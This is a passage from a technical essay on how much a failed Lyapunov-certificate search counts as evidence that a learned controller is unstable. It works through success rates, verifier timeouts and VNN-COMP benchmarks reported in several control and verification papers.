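When the claim covers a whole region instead of a single starting point, the search fails if any part of that region lies outside the certified set. On the power system, the sum-of-squares certificate would not prove a true claim about even a fifth of the region of attraction.

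Percentages like these also require knowing the true region, which may be far larger than researchers assumed. Many papers compare certified regions on an inverted pendulum with a particular linear controller. Liu and colleagues used a quadratic function to prove, in under a millisecond, that this closed-loop system is globally stable. Its true region is therefore the whole state space, and any bounded region that a method certifies is a vanishing share of it.

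### Success rates when training the controller too

Another way to look for c is to count how often a method succeeds over many controllers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together. They first estimate the region of attraction and draw training states from inside and outside the estimate, then look for counterexamples and train on them. They ran their method and several earlier ones five times on each system, with different random seeds.

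The paper's own method succeeded in every run. On six problems with two state variables, two earlier methods succeeded in 40% to 100% of the runs, depending on the problem. Each run produces a new controller, and some failures may come from controllers that are unstable, so the rates measure r, which is only a lower bound on c. Five runs also give a rough estimate at best, because a method that succeeds 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five.

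A success rate also means little without the size of the certified region. On the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, an earlier method called DITL succeeded in every run but certified an average volume of 0.021, while the two-stage method averaged 306. The volumes are for different controllers, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the true region DITL missed.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of their training method and applied three tests to the results. The trajectory test simulates random starts from the claimed region. The gradient test searches for counterexamples to the candidate, and formal verification attempts a proof. The table gives the share of cartpole runs that passed:

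| Training | Trajectory test | Gradient test | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Formal verification failed in all three incomplete versions, but the trajectory test shows that the causes differed. After the first stage alone, the sampled trajectories converged, and the problem was the candidate function. In the other two versions, the problem may have been the controller itself. These results don't quite prove that the first-stage controllers were stable, because the second stage adjusts the controller along with the Lyapunov function.

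On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the gradient test kept finding counterexamples even after long training, although more than a million sampled trajectories all converged. No system with six or more state variables got a full formal proof. For one of them, a planar quadrotor, the verifier proved only that trajectories can't leave one sublevel set. If most of these controllers are stable, as the simulations suggest, then c, the chance that a stable controller gets a formal proof, is close to zero on such systems, and a failed proof leaves the odds of instability almost unchanged.

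The verifier and its time limit also affect c. α,β-CROWN proved the conditions for seven of the benchmark systems, so those certificates are valid. With a one-hour limit, it would have verified six of them and dReal five. On the Van der Pol system, dReal took almost 11 hours and α,β-CROWN four seconds. On the cartpole, dReal returned no answer and α,β-CROWN needed about 21 hours. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a default time limit of 360 seconds for computing bounds with α,β-CROWN. A user who applied that limit to the cartpole would have recorded a failure for a stable loop.

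The odds calculation also assumes soundness, which some published methods lack. Li and colleagues point out that the method of Chang and colleagues, and a later one, don't ensure that the goal is an equilibrium, so their certificates don't guarantee convergence to it. If a method wrongly certifies a share e of the unstable loops, the factor after a failure is

(1 − e)/(1 − c).

For c = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the factor falls only from 20 to 18. A successful search loses more of its value as evidence. In the example with 1,000 controllers, the method would certify 760 stable and 20 unstable loops, so a certified controller would have a 2.6% chance of being unstable instead of zero.

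### Systems with a known Lyapunov function

We can measure c directly if we choose a Lyapunov function first and then build a system around it. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, generate training data this way. They draw a random function V that has its strict minimum at 0 and grows to infinity with distance. They then choose random functions h_i and a random vector field φ that is perpendicular to ∇V everywhere, and set

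f_i = −h_i² ∂V/∂x_i + φ_i.

Since φ·∇V = 0, the derivative of V along trajectories is

V̇ = −Σ h_i² (∂V/∂x_i)² ≤ 0.

One method builds a system f from a chosen Lyapunov function V, then simplifies f to hide how it was built. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to recover a Lyapunov function from the equations, and a separate program checks each answer. V may stay constant along some trajectories, so in general it proves only stability, not convergence to the equilibrium.

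On new systems generated in the same way as the training data, the transformer succeeded 99% of the time. On stable systems from other distributions, it succeeded 73% of the time, and adding 300 easier examples to the training data raised this to 84%. Since all the test systems were stable, these rates are estimates of c. If the prior probability of instability is 20%, a failure would raise it to 96% with c = 0.99, but only to 48% with c = 0.73. An engineer who applied the first test's c to the second kind of system would greatly overestimate the chance of instability.

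Alfarano and colleagues also tried randomly generated systems with no known Lyapunov function. The transformer found one for 10.1% of the polynomial systems and 12.7% of the non-polynomial ones. Existing methods found one for 2.1% of the polynomial systems. These rates are values of r. If half of the polynomial systems were unstable, a failed search by the transformer would raise the probability of instability from 50% to 56%, and a failed search by existing methods would raise it to 51%. Failure is weak evidence of instability with either approach, even though the transformer solves almost five times as many polynomial systems.

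Part of the failure rate comes from the checking program. The dReal-based checker timed out on 17.4% of functions known to be valid when given ten minutes, and on 5.9% when given an hour. For the sum-of-squares checker, the figures were 10.4% and 4.7%. Alfarano and colleagues count an undecided answer as wrong, so their success rates may be too low.

These figures also show how strongly a timeout counts against a single candidate. After ten minutes without an answer from the dReal-based checker, the odds that the candidate is invalid rise by a factor of at most 1/0.174, or about 5.7. After an hour, the factor is at most 17. The actual factors are smaller if the checker refutes some invalid candidates instead of timing out on them. Neither factor applies to the odds that the system itself is unstable.

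### Lyapunov problems in verification competitions

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, has included Lyapunov problems. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark with two controllers for a planar quadrotor, each with a quadratic Lyapunov function from earlier work. One controller receives the full state and the other estimates it from sensor outputs. In each problem, a verifier has 100 or 200 seconds to check the Lyapunov conditions on a random part of the original region. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the plant is a ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor, and the regions are random rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

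In the competition, the verifier receives a finished candidate and checks it on one part of the region. Counts of verified, falsified and unknown problems therefore can't be used as c, which also depends on finding a candidate and verifying it over the whole region. If a proof needed 100 such parts and a verifier settled each with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would complete the proof about 37% of the time.

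The choice of problems also favours controllers that are easy to certify. The team that develops α,β-CROWN proposed both benchmarks. For the second, they trained the controller and the Lyapunov function with CT-BaB, a method that makes later verification easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) limits the total running time of a benchmark to six hours, which would exclude the 21-hour cartpole proof.

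The scoring affects how many answers are "unknown". A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being correct is above 15/16, or about 94%. Developers therefore have a reason to make their tools return "unknown" in doubtful cases.

Counts of falsified problems from different years aren't strictly comparable. Before 2026, the competition organisers accepted a counterexample if it violated the condition within a numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could then both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it meets the specification exactly.

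### Policies trained without a certificate

Most of these results concern systems built or trained together with a Lyapunov function. An engineer is more likely to have a finished policy from reinforcement learning. Long and colleagues tested such policies from three standard training algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC.

Their candidate starts from the value function J, which the algorithm learns as an estimate of future cost, and adds a trained correction φ:

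V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²,

with a small β > 0. The first two terms are zero at the goal and the last makes V positive elsewhere. As in their test for the discounted regulator, only a weighted average of V over the next M states has to fall, here by a chosen fraction. A second network chooses the weights for each state.

This helps on the pendulum because its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth to build momentum. That makes it hard to find a function that falls at every step. Earlier certificates typically covered only a small neighbourhood of the upright position.

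With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states for policies from all three algorithms. With M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 sampled cartpole states for SAC and TD-MPC. Both tests excluded a small ball around the goal. By the 3/N bound, violations probably occupy less than 0.03% of the region sampled for the pendulum and less than 0.0003% of the region sampled for the cartpole, but the samples don't prove that the condition holds everywhere.

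The reported cartpole results leave out the PPO policy, which failed from some starting states. Excluding it is reasonable for estimating c, which concerns only stable loops, but the 100% isn't a success rate over all the policies. The results suggest that candidates of this form suit many working policies. They don't give a value of c for formal proofs, and Long and colleagues say that verifying such policies together with learned weights and certificates is still computationally difficult.

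They obtained formal proofs in a separate experiment, in which they trained the controller and the certificate together and kept the weights fixed. α,β-CROWN verified regions with these volumes:

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The certified region more than doubled for the pendulum and grew by about 10% for the other two. But each column has a different controller, so the true region of attraction may have grown too. Isolating the effect of the certificate requires keeping the controller fixed and changing only the number of steps. In the scalar discounted regulator, where this was done, the two-step test raised the certified share of stable discounts from 29% to 57%.

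### Choosing c for a new controller

A value of c applies only to particular search settings and a particular population of loops, and an average over a mixed population can mislead. Suppose half of the stable loops have two state variables and c = 0.95, and the other half have 12 state variables and c = 0.05. The average c is 0.5, which gives a factor of 2, but the correct factor is 20 for a failure on a small loop and 1.05 for a failure on a large one. The test loops should therefore resemble the new one in number of state variables, network size, training method and size of the claimed region.

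Published success rates will usually be too high for a new policy, because researchers choose benchmarks on which certification is possible, and many train the controller so that certification succeeds. An engineer who takes c = 0.95 from such a benchmark, when the true value for the policy is 0.3, will calculate an 83% chance of instability instead of 26%.

Several failed searches may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that two methods each certify 70% of the stable loops. If they fail independently on stable loops, both fail on 9% of them, and two failures raise a 20% prior probability of instability to 74%. If they always fail on the same stable loops, both fail on 30%, and the second failure adds nothing to the 45% reached after the first. The second failure therefore adds more evidence when the second method would certify more of the stable loops that the first misses. It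 may certify few of them if the methods use the same verifier or similar templates. For the stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane, searches at degrees 2, 4 and 6 all fail for the same reason.

An engineer can't determine c, the fraction of stable controllers that the search certifies, from certificates and failing trajectories alone. Suppose the search certifies 60 of 100 similar controllers and a falsifier finds failing trajectories for 10 others, which leaves 30 undecided. Then c is 60/90, or about 0.67, if all 30 are stable, and 1 if they are all unstable.

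The engineer could choose ten of the 30 at random and study them with slower methods until each is proved stable or unstable. If all ten are stable, then at 95% confidence at most six of the original 30 are unstable. This works only if the slower methods settle every controller in the sample, because any they leave undecided may be the unstable ones.
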